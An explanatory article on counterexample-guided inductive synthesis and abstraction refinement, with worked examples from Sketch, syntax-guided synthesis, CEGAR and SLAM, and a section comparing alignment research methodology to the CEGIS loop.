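# Counterexample-guided synthesis and refinement, and what their guarantees are worth without a formal specification

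## The problem that counterexample loops solve

Counterexample-guided methods are search procedures in computer science. One part proposes a solution, another looks for a case in which it fails, and each failure constrains the next proposal. Two of these methods are standard in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that programs and circuits behave as their designers intend. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) builds a program that meets a requirement. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) checks an existing system using a simplified model, adding detail wherever the model proves too coarse. Some researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, use an informal version of the loop in which people propose solutions and look for failures in ordinary language.

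### One answer for every case

The methods share a target, which is a claim of the form "there is an x such that for all y, P(x, y) holds". Logicians write it like this:

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

The signs ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all") are quantifiers, and P is a condition that relates x to y. For example, a caterer might need to choose one dish that every guest at a wedding can eat. Here x is the dish, y is a guest, and P(x, y) means that guest y can eat dish x.

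Swapping the quantifiers in "there is a dish that every guest can eat" gives a much weaker claim, "for every guest there is a dish that the guest can eat." The weaker claim is true of almost any buffet, but it is no use to someone who will serve the same plate three hundred times. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, but not the reverse.

Programmers fall into the same confusion. A 2026 University of Washington course on programming with automated solvers uses the example of finding a constant c such that c · y = y + y for every integer y. The answer is 2. The course uses Rosette, a language that passes such questions to a solver. If the programmer declares both c and y as unknowns and asks for a solution, Rosette returns c = 0 and y = 0, which satisfies the equation because 0 · 0 = 0 + 0. The programmer wanted one c that works for every y (∃c ∀y) but asked for any pair that satisfies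 the equation (∃c ∃y). Once the programmer marks y as universal, Rosette returns c = 2.

In this example, the *specification* is the requirement that the equation hold for every integer y. A specification states precisely which behaviors are acceptable, so that a proposed answer can be checked against it. A *candidate* is any value of c that the search proposes, and the *candidate space* is the set of all values it may propose, here the integers. A *counterexample* is a specific case in which a candidate violates the specification. For the candidate c = 0, the case y = 1 is a counterexample, because 0 · 1 is 0 while 1 + 1 is 2.

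In realistic problems the candidate is a whole program rather than a number. *CEGIS and Synthesis*, a 2026 textbook chapter for users of the modeling language Forge, asks for a program that takes an integer and returns true exactly when the integer is even. The candidates are then programs, and y ranges over their possible inputs.

### Why two quantifiers are hard to search directly

This field relies mainly on three kinds of tool. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either returns values that make the formula true or reports that no such values exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve integers, arrays and other kinds of data. A model checker takes a description of a system and a property, and either proves that every possible run of the system has the property or returns a run that violates it.

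Such solvers handle "there is" directly by finding a suitable value. They handle "for all" by looking for a value that makes the negated statement true. To prove that 2 · y = y + y for every integer y, the programmer has the solver search for a y with 2 · y ≠ y + y. If the solver determines that no such y exists, the original statement is proved.

The detour fails when one quantifier is nested inside the other. The negation of ∃x ∀y P(x, y) is ∀x ∃y ¬P(x, y), where ¬ means "not", and this formula still has two quantifiers, in the opposite order. Even when every variable can only be true or false, complexity theorists place the two-quantifier problem one level above ordinary SAT in their hierarchy of difficulty, and they believe it is strictly harder.

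One can eliminate "for all y" by writing out every case and joining the cases with "and", but this is practical only when there are few cases, as with ten wedding guests. Forge gives the example of finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network without forming a cycle. A spanning tree t is minimal if every other spanning tree t₂ costs at least as much, so the problem has the form "some t, all t₂". With only five points there are 25 possible directed links, counting links from a point to itself, so t₂ ranges over 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 sets of links. Excluding links from a point to itself still leaves 2²⁰ sets, more than a million. The Forge engine does not attempt the expansion and stops when a user enters such a constraint. If y ranges over the integers, the expansion is impossible because there are infinitely many cases.

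Yet it is easy to test whether a particular tree is minimal by searching for a single spanning tree with lower total weight. That query has only one quantifier. So a solver can check a given answer even where it can't search for an answer over all cases at once, and the loop uses such checks to guide the search.

### The four steps

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an essay on his research methodology, and a reader's comment beneath it gives a compact statement of the general procedure. Lightly reworded, it runs:

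1. Choose some x to begin with, and start an empty collection Y.
2. Look for a y that makes P(x, y) false. If there is none, stop, because x is the answer. If there is one, put it in Y.
3. Look for an x that makes P(x, y) true for every y in Y, and make that the new x.
4. Go back to step 2.

As the commenter points out, the attraction is that the original claim has two quantifiers and no step ever has to deal with more than one. In step 2 the candidate x is already fixed, so the query is ∃y ¬P(x, y), with y the only unknown. Step 3 looks as though it still contains a "for all", but Y is a short finite collection y₁, …, yₖ, and the solver can simply receive the cases written out:

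∃x [ P(x, y₁) ∧ P(x, y₂) ∧ … ∧ P(x, yₖ) ]

where ∧ means "and". This is the same expansion that was hopeless for 33 million sets of links. It is manageable here because Y holds only the cases that have actually defeated some candidate.

The *synthesizer* carries out step 3 by proposing a candidate consistent with every counterexample so far. The *verifier* carries out step 2, either proving that a candidate meets the specification or returning a counterexample. These names vary between papers. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), for instance, describes a learner that queries an oracle, whose counterexamples refute candidate programs.

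On the doubling problem, the loop takes two rounds. Initially Y is empty, so any value of c is allowed, and the synthesizer returns c = 0. The verifier searches for a y with 0 · y ≠ y + y and returns y = 1. The synthesizer must then satisfy c · 1 = 1 + 1, and the only solution is c = 2. The verifier finds no y with 2 · y ≠ y + y, so the loop ends after four solver calls, having needed only one stored case to find a c that works for every integer.

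The loop does not always go so well. Suppose a candidate for the even-number program gives the wrong answer on 100. The loop then requires the next program to be right about 100, but by itself this rules out only programs that make that same mistake. Forge warns of a synthesizer that patches its program for 100, then for 101, then for 102, and so on, never reaching the general rule. How much one counterexample helps depends on the candidate space and on how the synthesizer searches it.

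The comment also leaves out the case where no x in step 3 survives every case in Y, which also ends the loop. Seshia's (2015) lecture slides, *Synthesis, Verification, and Inductive Learning*, show the loop with two exits, one where verification succeeds and one where synthesis fails. Any candidate that meets the full specification must also survive the cases in Y. If nothing in the candidate space survives them, nothing in it meets the specification, and the problem is *unrealizable*.

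Seshia's slides use this diagram for both CEGIS and CEGAR. The candidate is a program in CEGIS and, on Seshia's reading, the simplified model in CEGAR. He also finds the pattern in many SMT solvers, where a SAT solver proposes an assignment of true and false values and a second solver checks whether it is consistent with the rules of arithmetic or some other theory. Each rejection gives the SAT solver a new constraint.

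### What the loop saves in practice

The author of the Forge chapter wrote a small Python program to compare the loop with the direct approach, in which the SMT solver Z3 receives the whole two-quantifier formula in one query. Both methods had to find short programs for five tasks. These are the results with no limit on the range of inputs:

| Task | Loop (CPU seconds) | Single query (CPU seconds) |
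|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.016 | 0.306 |
| Largest of three numbers | 0.037 | 1.024 |
| Forcing a value into a given range | 0.369 | no answer in 60 |
| Counting the 1-bits in a number | no answer in 60 | no answer in 60 |
| Multiplication, without enough operators to express it | 12.641 (no such program) | no answer in 60 |

The author ran each comparison only once and says that it is not statistically sound. The 60-second limit also measures elapsed time rather than processor time. The exact ratios therefore mean little, but a warm cache is unlikely to explain the difference between a third of a second and more than a minute. The multiplication problem is unrealizable, which the loop reported and the single query failed to determine. Neither method solved the bit-counting problem. Even with the loop, one-quantifier queries can be hard, and nothing in the four steps limits how many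 rounds the loop will need.

Researchers on quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs), which contain only true-or-false variables but may alternate ∃ and ∀ many times, have extended the idea. *Expansion-Based QBF Solving Without Recursion* (2018) describes the two-quantifier version as a pair of SAT solvers, one for the existential variables and one for the universal, each passing its solutions to the other as new constraints. In *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement* (posted in 2026 but considerably older), Janota, Klieber and colleagues applied the loop recursively to longer chains of quantifiers and outperformed existing solvers on several families of benchmark formulas. However, according to *QBF Solving by Counterexample-guided Expansion* (2016), which proposes a different generalization of CEGIS, recursive methods scale poorly as the number of alternations grows.

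### Alignment proposals as candidates

In an essay, Christiano described his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm for training an aligned AI and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm goes badly wrong. One reader compared this to a general problem-solving technique known as red-penning. Another replied that both were counterexample-guided techniques and named CEGIS and CEGAR as examples from programming languages. The reply also spelled out the claim that Christiano's method tries to establish, which is that there is an alignment proposal that is safe in every plausible world.

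On this reading, x is an alignment proposal, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. The two problems have a similar structure. Nobody can list every world an advanced AI might face, just as nobody can list every integer, but a person can often describe a specific way for a given proposal to fail. A researcher who keeps a record of those failures and requires the next proposal to survive all of them is carrying out steps 2 and 3 by hand.

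In the doubling problem P is an equation, and a solver can settle its truth for any c and y. Here P relies on the words "safe" and "plausible", and two careful people may disagree about whether a given proposal is safe in a given world, or whether the world is plausible enough to count. Christiano accepts a version of this point. A theorist who worries about a hard case for a graph algorithm can write down every vertex and edge, whereas nobody can make a story about the world fully precise. He thinks that in practice this is usually a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph either, and because the parts of a failure story that matter can often be made quite specific. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the same method, describes plans and objections as starting very informal and becoming very formal late in the process.

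Even if formality is a matter of degree, the stopping rule in step 2 makes it doubtful that the loop's assurance is too. When an SMT solver finds that no y defeats x, the result is a proof about every possible y, whereas researchers who cannot think of a world that defeats a proposal have shown only that their search has not found one so far. Part of that gap comes from the verifier, since people miss things, and so do automated tests run against an exact P. Another part comes from the missing specification, and a better search would not close it, because there is no settled fact about what the search is looking for. These two sources are easy to confuse, and the value of the analogy between alignment research and CEGIS depends on which of them weakens the assurance. Which of the loop's guarantees depend on P being written down formally, and which would hold without it?

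## Synthesizing a program from counterexamples

The loop's guarantees are strongest in CEGIS, where the condition P is a formula or a piece of code and a solver can determine whether it holds. An early and influential version comes from Sketch, a programming language that Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006). Sketch is for programmers who know the general shape of a solution but find it tedious and error-prone to work out details such as which bits to mask or how far to shift a word.

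### Writing the specification and the sketch

The programmer starts with the specification. It can be a logical formula, but Sketch users often write a slow, obvious version of the program instead. Suppose the task is to find the rightmost 0 in a 32-bit word x and return a word with a single 1 in that position. The reference program checks the bits one at a time from the right until it meets a 0. The programmer also half remembers a much faster trick. It adds something to x, flips some bits, and combines two words with AND, which keeps a 1 only where both words have a 1.

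The programmer writes down this much as a *sketch*, a partial program with holes marked ??:

~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

Here ~ flips every bit and & is bitwise AND. The synthesizer must fill the holes with constants that make the program match the reference program on every input. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, reports that the synthesizer finds ~(x + 0) & (x + 1) in less than a second. To learn whether the same sketch can find the rightmost 1, the programmer pairs it with a different reference program. The synthesizer again finds suitable constants in less than a second.

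Although each hole holds only a constant, holes can express larger choices. The line "if (??) A else B" lets the synthesizer choose between two statements, and chains of such choices let it pick an expression from a list or put several statements in order. If c stands for the contents of all the holes and x for the program's input, the task has the two-quantifier form that the loop handles:

∃c ∀x: sketch(x, c) = reference(x)

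### The procedure and its choices

Applied to programs, the loop's four steps and two exits look like this in pseudocode, with E as the set of stored inputs:

```
E ← { one random input }
repeat
    search for a c that meets the specification on every x in E
    if there is none: stop and report that the problem is unrealizable
    search for an x on which the program with this c fails
    if there is none: stop and return the program
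    add x to E
```

The programmer decides how large the candidate space is. Sketch starts with a narrow range of values for each hole and widens it if the synthesizer finds no candidate, so "unrealizable" means only that nothing in the current space works. Often the cause is a mistake in the sketch. Solar-Lezama's *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* gives the example of a programmer who sketches a list-reversal routine and forgets to include the null pointer among the permitted values. Such mistakes can be hard to find, because a partial program can be harder to debug than a complete one.

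Sketch uses one SAT solver to propose candidates and another to verify them. Every x in E is a known value, so Sketch can compute the reference program's output on x beforehand and give the proposing solver only the required result. A complicated reference program therefore adds little work to proposing, though it can still slow down verification. The loop can use any verifier that produces concrete failing inputs.

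When a program fails on many inputs, the solver's internal heuristics may determine which kind of failing input the verifier returns, as *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* points out. A very small example shows that this can make a large difference to the number of rounds.

### A four-bit example

Let x be a 4-bit number, from 0 to 15. The program must clear the lowest 1 in x, so that 1100 becomes 1000, and must leave 0 unchanged. The sketch is

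f(x) = x AND (x + c) modulo 16

with a single hole c, which can be any number from 0 to 15. "Modulo 16" means that sums wrap around to 0 after 15. Suppose that E starts empty, that the synthesizer always proposes the smallest c that fits the stored inputs, and that the verifier always returns the smallest x that fails.

The first proposal is c = 0, which makes f(x) equal to x AND x, or just x. Input 0 passes. Input 1 should become 0 but remains 1, so the verifier returns x = 1. From now on the synthesizer needs 1 AND (1 + c) to be 0. This requires 1 + c to be even, so c must be odd, and eight of the sixteen constants survive. The whole run looks like this:

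| Round | Constants still possible | Proposed c | Counterexample | f(x), which should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 (all) | 0 | x = 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 8 (the odd numbers) | 1 | x = 2 | 2 AND 3 = 2 |
| 3 | 4 (3, 7, 11, 15) | 3 | x = 4 | 4 AND 7 = 4 |
| 4 | 2 (7, 15) | 7 | x = 8 | 8 AND 15 = 8 |
| 5 | 1 (15) | 15 | none | |

Adding 15 modulo 16 is the same as subtracting 1, so the loop has found x AND (x − 1), a standard trick. Subtracting 1 turns the lowest 1 into a 0 and any 0s to its right into 1s, and leaves the higher bits unchanged. The AND keeps only those higher bits.

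Each counterexample halved the number of constants because it tested a single bit of x + c. AND gives 0 in every position where x has a 0, so an input tests x + c only in the positions where x has a 1. The inputs 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 in binary, so each has only one such position.

If the verifier instead returns the largest failing input, the counterexample for c = 0 is x = 15, or 1111 in binary, which tests all four bits at once. ANDing a four-bit number with 15 leaves it unchanged, so f(15) is 15 + c modulo 16. This must equal 14, so c must be 15. The second proposal is therefore correct, and the loop needs one counterexample instead of four.

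Both verifiers lead to the same program here, but in a different number of rounds. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) asked whether the kind of counterexample can also affect which problems the loop can solve. They proved that always returning the smallest counterexample does not enlarge the set of candidate spaces in which the loop can succeed. Limiting counterexamples by the examples seen in earlier rounds lets the loop succeed in some new spaces but makes it fail in some where it could succeed before.

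### What Sketch could solve

Solar-Lezama and colleagues tested the original Sketch on small but intricate routines, mostly ones that manipulate bits. They also used it for the core of AES, a standard encryption cipher. Fast versions of AES replace much of the arithmetic with lookup tables, and the sketch left four tables of 256 entries completely blank. These are some of the results, with the time for proposing and verifying added together:

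| Task | Input bits | Bits to fill in | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a word | 4 | 45 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Parity of a word | 32 | 45 | 24 | 55 |
| Counting the 1s in a word | 16 | 173 | 21 | 1,019 |
| Reversing a word | 64 | 522 | 59 | 99 |
| Checksum with lookup tables | 32 | 8,192 | 511 | 813 |
| One round of AES | 256 | 32,768 | 655 | 4,733 |

For AES, 655 rounds determined all 32,768 unknown bits, although the program has 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs. The finished cipher took less than 10% longer to run than the hand-optimized version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and ran about 900 times faster than the reference program.

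Across the benchmarks, the number of rounds grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits in the sketch rather than the number of possible inputs. The parity task fits this pattern less well, because its sketch has 45 unknown bits at every word length but the rounds rise from 4 to 24. That increase is still modest compared with the growth in possible inputs, from 16 to more than four billion.

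The number of rounds is a poor guide to running time. In a separate experiment on counting 1s, the unaided synthesizer took 31 rounds and 1,594 seconds. The team then specified that the first shift was by one place and that each later shift was a multiple of the one before. With this hint, the synthesizer took 29 rounds but only 22 seconds, because each search for a candidate was much faster.

*Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) extended the method to programs in which several threads run at once and share memory. Such programs are hard to write because the threads' steps can interleave in a huge number of orders, and an error may appear in only a few of them. This version used the model checker SPIN as its verifier, and its counterexamples were traces, which record the order of the steps and which thread executed each one, rather than inputs.

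A trace is harder to reuse than an input. Any candidate can run on the input x = 4, but a trace describes the steps of one particular program, and the next candidate may contain different statements in a different order. The team therefore kept the order of whatever steps the two programs share. If thread 1 reads a value before thread 2 overwrites it in a trace, the synthesizer tests later candidates with those two steps in the same order. This does not always reproduce the original error, but it worked well on the errors the team examined by hand.

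One benchmark came from an undergraduate exam, which asked for a queue that many threads can use at once without locks. Fewer than 30% of the students answered correctly. A sketch for the operation that adds an item covered 1,975,680 candidate programs, and a second sketch for removing an item brought the total to about 10⁸. The synthesizer found a correct pair in ten rounds and about 52 minutes. For a barrier, which makes threads wait until all have reached the same point, it took nine rounds and 66 seconds to search about 10⁷ candidates.

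The loop can also usefully end by reporting that no candidate works. One textbook problem is whether a certain list operation that takes two locks could use only one. The synthesizer correctly concluded that it could not, after seven counterexamples and 100 seconds. When one thread only added items and the other only removed them, it found a version that works with one lock.

All these results hold only within bounds the user sets, such as the number of threads and steps. For some of the queue sketches, the team had to verify with more than two threads, or more than one operation per thread, to get programs that also worked on larger cases.

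The candidate in the loop does not have to be a program. *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with Isolde* (2026) describes a tool that uses two solvers in the same way to construct database histories (records of transactions) that break a given rule about how transactions may interfere with each other.

### Why a few counterexamples often suffice

Solar-Lezama attributes these low numbers to an empirical regularity, the "bounded observation hypothesis", that a small set of inputs is often enough to determine a correct completion of a sketch. For example, a routine that removes an item from a linked list has an ordinary case, where the item is in the middle, and a few special cases, such as removing the first, last or only item. A completion of the sketch that handles all of these probably handles every list. The verifier finds the cases, so nobody has to think of them in advance.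 Each counterexample is a case that the earlier ones didn't cover, because the candidate it refutes had passed all of them.

One input can eliminate many programs at once, so the number of rounds grows much more slowly than the candidate space. Across 30 benchmarks, Solar-Lezama found that the number of rounds rose with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates. On the fitted line, each extra round corresponded to a candidate space about 2¹⁵ times larger. In the concurrent benchmarks, the factor was closer to ten. Many settings of the holes also produce the same program, so the loop rejects them together. One sketch had 259 five-bit holes, almost 1,300 bits in all, but they described only about 4 × 10¹⁴ (roughly 2⁴⁹) different expressions.

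Some sketches do not behave this way. Solar-Lezama included one that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries are all left blank. Each input reveals only one entry, so the loop needed as many rounds as there are inputs. AES is a milder case, since one input reads only 16 of the 1,024 table entries.

The choice of counterexample mattered less on these benchmarks than in the four-bit example. When Solar-Lezama repeated the runs with different random starting inputs, the number of rounds had a standard deviation of at most two for 25 of the 30 benchmarks. The variation is still large enough that researchers allow for it. *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2025) reports averages of three runs for the bit-manipulation problems that need a CEGIS loop.

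### Describing the candidates with a grammar

By 2013 many research groups had built synthesizers, each with its own way of describing candidate programs, but had no common basis for comparing them. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, proposed a shared format in which the user supplies a logical formula as the specification and a grammar that defines the permitted expressions.

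Suppose the specification requires that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and that f(x, y) ≥ x for all integers x and y. If the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, the problem is unrealizable. Every such sum has the form ax + by + c, and the first condition requires a = b. If both are 0, the result is a constant, and some x exceeds it. If both are positive, a sufficiently negative y makes the result less than x. If the grammar allows comparisons and "if" expressions, "if x ≥ y then x else y" is a solution.

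A sketch with three holes could have described the sums but not all of the second grammar, because "if" expressions can nest to any depth. The synthesizer therefore has to search for an expression of unknown size. Alur and colleagues compared three ways of doing this inside a CEGIS loop.

The *enumerative* method builds expressions in order of size. When synthesizing the maximum of x and y, it proposed x, then y, then 1, then x + y, and each time the verifier returned a pair of numbers on which the proposal was wrong. The fifth proposal, "if x ≤ y then y else x", was correct. By then the method had enumerated about 200 expressions but sent only five to the verifier, because it first tested each one on the stored counterexamples. To save work, when two expressions gave the same results on all the stored counterexamples, it kept only one as a building block for larger expressions.

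The *symbolic* method turns the search into a formula for an SMT solver, much as Sketch does for a SAT solver. The *stochastic* method starts from a random expression and keeps replacing random parts of it, favoring changes that satisfy more of the stored examples.

The enumerative method was faster than the stochastic one on all but two benchmarks. The symbolic method was the slowest on a set of 57 bit-manipulation problems and failed to finish 29 of them, partly because it was a simple prototype. Sketch, which is also symbolic but much more carefully tuned, failed on only 11. The problems also suited enumeration, because none required finding an unusual constant. Every method was slower on at least some problems when the grammar included operators that the solution did not need.

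Researchers still use a later version of the format. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) tests language models as synthesizers on 148 problems written in that version and compares them with the solver cvc5.

### Learning more from each failure

Unusual constants can make the ordinary loop extremely slow. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories* (Abate, David and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that must be negative when x is below 334,455 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the synthesizer already knows that the program has the form "if x < ? then −1 else 0". It guesses 0, and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0. It guesses 1, and the verifier returns x = 1. If this continues, the loop will make 334,455 wrong guesses before the right one.

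As in the four-bit example, a different counterexample would have helped. If the verifier had returned x = 334,454 in the first round, that input would have ruled out every wrong guess up to that point. But an ordinary verifier isn't designed to favor that input.

After each failure, CEGIS(T), a method proposed by Abate and colleagues, removes the constants from the failed candidate and uses a second solver to check whether any constants would make a program of that shape correct. The T stands for the theory in which this solver reasons, such as integer arithmetic. If suitable constants exist, the solver returns them and the search is over. If not, the synthesizer excludes every program of that shape from the rest of the search after that single failure.

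In the example, the first candidate might be f(x) = 0. Its shape is "always return v", and no v works because v would have to be both negative and 0, so the method blocks that shape. The next candidate might be "if x < 100 then −3 else 1", which has the right shape, but 100 and 1 are wrong. The solver finds that 334,455, −1 and 0 work as the three constants, so the method solves the problem after two candidates.

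The second solver looks for constants that work for every x, so its problem again has two quantifiers. But this is much easier than searching over all programs, because the program is fixed except for a few numbers. The team tried two methods, and the better one used Z3.

On 80 benchmarks with a limit of ten minutes each, CEGIS(T) solved 56, compared with 35 for the team's ordinary CEGIS and 30 for CVC4, a leading solver at the time. Most of the gain came from problems that ask for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. Their solutions often need an arbitrary constant, and CEGIS(T) solved 33 of the 48, against 16 for ordinary CEGIS and 6 for CVC4. CVC4 was much faster on the problems it solved, and it was better at long programs with many comparisons, solving all seven while CEGIS(T) solved three.

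The more recent algorithm in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) also generalizes from each counterexample, turning it into a constraint on how later candidates may be written. If its counterexample generator finds nothing wrong with a program, the theorem prover ACL2s carries out a final check.

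## Verifying a system by refining a simplified model

CEGIS builds a program to meet a specification. Often the system already exists, and engineers want to know whether it meets its specification. In principle, a model checker can determine this by exploring every state the system can reach, where a state is the value of every variable at one moment.

The obstacle is the number of states. A circuit with 500 one-bit latches has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰), and each additional latch doubles the number. Researchers call this the *state explosion problem*. Since the late 1980s, model checkers have stored large sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) recounts that this let researchers handle some systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. But the method's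 performance is highly unpredictable, and many large industrial designs still could not be checked.

### Merging states

CEGAR checks a smaller model instead. An *abstraction* merges many states of a system into one and allows at least every behavior of the original. Clarke and colleagues use a kind called *existential abstraction*, which follows two rules:

- An abstract state is a possible starting state if at least one of the real states in it is.
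- The model can move from abstract state A to abstract state B if the system can move from at least one real state in A to at least one in B.

Write h(s) for the abstract state that contains the real state s, and R(s, t) for "the system can move from s to t". The second rule is then

A → B exactly when ∃s ∃t [ h(s) = A ∧ h(t) = B ∧ R(s, t) ]

These rules guarantee that every real run has a counterpart in the abstraction. If the system can pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the abstraction can pass through h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂) and so on. Suppose a specification requires every run to have some property, and every run of the abstraction has it. A real run without the property would have a counterpart without it, but the abstraction has no such run, so the real system also meets the specification.

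The argument requires merged states to agree on every basic fact the specification mentions. If the specification mentions whether a light is red, no abstract state may combine states where the light is red with states where it is not. The argument also covers only claims about all runs. Proving that some run exists in the abstraction does not prove that it exists in the system, because the abstraction may contain runs that the system lacks.

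Those extra runs can also cause false alarms. A US traffic light changes from red to green, from green to yellow, and from yellow back to red. It satisfies the specification that, at every point on every run, the light will eventually be red. Suppose the abstraction keeps red separate but merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The change from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", so the model allows a run that starts at red and then stays in "go" forever. A model checker reports that this run never returns to red. The real light cannot do this, because yellow always leads to red. A failure that occurs in the abstraction but cannot occur in the real system is a *spurious counterexample*.

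### The refinement procedure

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, gave an automatic procedure for finding and removing such false alarms:

1. Build a first abstraction from the text of the design.
2. Model-check the abstraction. If it meets the specification, stop, because the system does too.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the real system. If a real run can follow it, stop and report the error.
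4. If no real run can, find the shortest initial part of the counterexample that cannot be replayed.
5. Split the last abstract state that the replay reached, so that this counterexample disappears.
6. Go back to step 2.

In step 1, the tool collects the conditions that appear in the specification and in the design's own branches, and merges states that satisfy exactly the same conditions. In one of the team's examples, x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine combinations fall into five groups. (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong together because both satisfy x = y and neither satisfies the other two conditions.

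The replay in step 3 keeps track of every real state that could match the counterexample so far. For the traffic light the counterexample is infinite, but a finite replay is enough. Clarke and colleagues proved that the tool only has to repeat the loop one more time than the number of real states in the loop's smallest abstract state. Here "go" contains two real states, so the tool repeats it three times. A real run that stayed in "go" for three steps would have to visit green or yellow twice, and could then circle between those visits forever. The replay, however, gets stuck:

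| Counterexample | Real states that match so far |
|---|---|
| red | red |
| go | green |
| go | yellow |
| go | none |

The replay stops at yellow, which, unlike green, has no step to another "go" state. The tool therefore splits "go" into green and yellow, and the next check succeeds. Because the original system has only three states, the refined model is identical to it, and the abstraction has saved nothing.

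A second example from the same team has twelve states in four groups: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The model checker reports a run through all four groups in order. When the run is replayed on the original states, it can reach only state 9 in the third group, which has no step into the fourth. State 7 has such a step, but no run reaches it. The false run appeared because merging 7 and 9 let a run arrive at 9 and leave from 7, so any split that separates them removes it. State 8 is neither reachable nor connected to the fourth group, so it can go on either side. The other three groups stay unchanged.

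The best split creates the fewest new groups, which keeps the model small. It is easy to find in this example but hard in general. In a real design, a state combines many variables, and the tool splits the range of each variable, or of each cluster of related variables, separately. Each split therefore applies to every combination of the other variables' values. In one case with two variables of three values each, one correct refinement produces six groups and another only four. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest refinement, the one with the fewest groups, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT. The difficulty comes from states like 8, which could go on either side. If there are none, a fast algorithm finds it. The team's tool therefore groups these states with the ones like 7 and runs the fast algorithm. The resulting split always removes the counterexample but may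 create more groups than necessary.

The procedure always terminates on a finite system, because each refinement splits at least one group of states and a group with a single state cannot be split. In the worst case, the tool keeps splitting until it has rebuilt the original system. Clarke and colleagues call the method complete, meaning that it always either proves the specification or finds a real counterexample, if violations of the specification take the form of a finite path or a path that ends in a loop. Some specifications about all runs have more complicated counterexamples, and the proof does not cover those specifications.

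### Results on hardware

The team compared its tool with an ordinary model checker that first discarded every variable with no influence on the specification. Refinement cut the total time from 2,343 seconds to 546 on a PCI bus design, and from 617 seconds to 15 on one industrial design. On a smaller design, the time fell only from 35 seconds to 30.

The hardest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches. Two leading model checkers failed to verify it. The new tool abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and, after three refinements, found a subtle, previously unknown error. An earlier team had missed this error when they checked the design with a method in which the user restricts the search by hand.

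People had done much of the simplification in advance, and CEGAR automated only the last stage. The full design was about 61,500 lines long. Its verifiers left out three operational units irrelevant to the bus transactions they wanted to check, which reduced it to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu engineers then removed the data path, which left the 500 latches.

Spurious counterexamples had also been used before. Clarke and colleagues trace their use to the *localization reduction*, which Robert Kurshan described in a 1994 book. Kurshan's method starts with the few components closest to the specification and lets every other variable take any value at any time. If a counterexample is spurious, the method restores more variables. Each variable is either fully present or unconstrained. The 2000 procedure can also keep part of the information about a variable, such as whether it is less than another,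 so each refinement can be much smaller.

### From circuits to programs

Programs are harder to check because procedure calls can nest to any depth and the number of states may be infinite. Microsoft Research took up the problem in early 2000 with the SLAM project. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) describes the project's goal as checking automatically that a C program correctly uses the interface to an external library. The main application was device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware.

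SLAM uses *predicate abstraction*. A predicate is a statement about the program's variables, such as x > 0, and the abstraction records only whether each chosen predicate is true. The result is a *Boolean program*, which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls as the original but only true-or-false variables, one for each predicate. Where the predicates do not determine which way a branch goes, the Boolean program may go either way, so it allows every run of the original. Leaving procedure calls aside, a Boolean program with k locations and n variables has at most k × 2ⁿ states (Dillig, *Predicate Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*), and a model checker can explore all of them if n is small.

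SLAM's developers give an example in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*. The rule is that a program must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation, and the driver code has this form:

```
if (x > 0) acquire the lock
copy some data
if (x > 0) release the lock
```

At first the only predicate is "the lock is held", which comes from the rule. The Boolean program has no information about x, so it can skip the first branch and take the second, releasing a lock that it never acquired. SLAM turns this path into a formula and uses a solver to check whether any input makes the real program follow it. No input does, because x > 0 would have to be false at the first branch and true at the second, and x does not change in between. The path is therefore spurious, so SLAM adds the predicate x > 0, and the new Boolean program takes either both branches or neither. Checking this new program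 proves that the code follows the rule.

During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran a tool based on SLAM on its drivers after all its other tools had been run, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. For one family of drivers, 90% of the reported defects were real, and for a newer family, 98% were. In a later run on 100 drivers and 80 rules, more than 97% of the 8,000 checks found a bug or produced a proof within 20 minutes. The largest of these drivers had about 30,000 lines. SLAM cannot handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, and in practice it cannot prove properties that depend on the detailed structure of linked data in memory.

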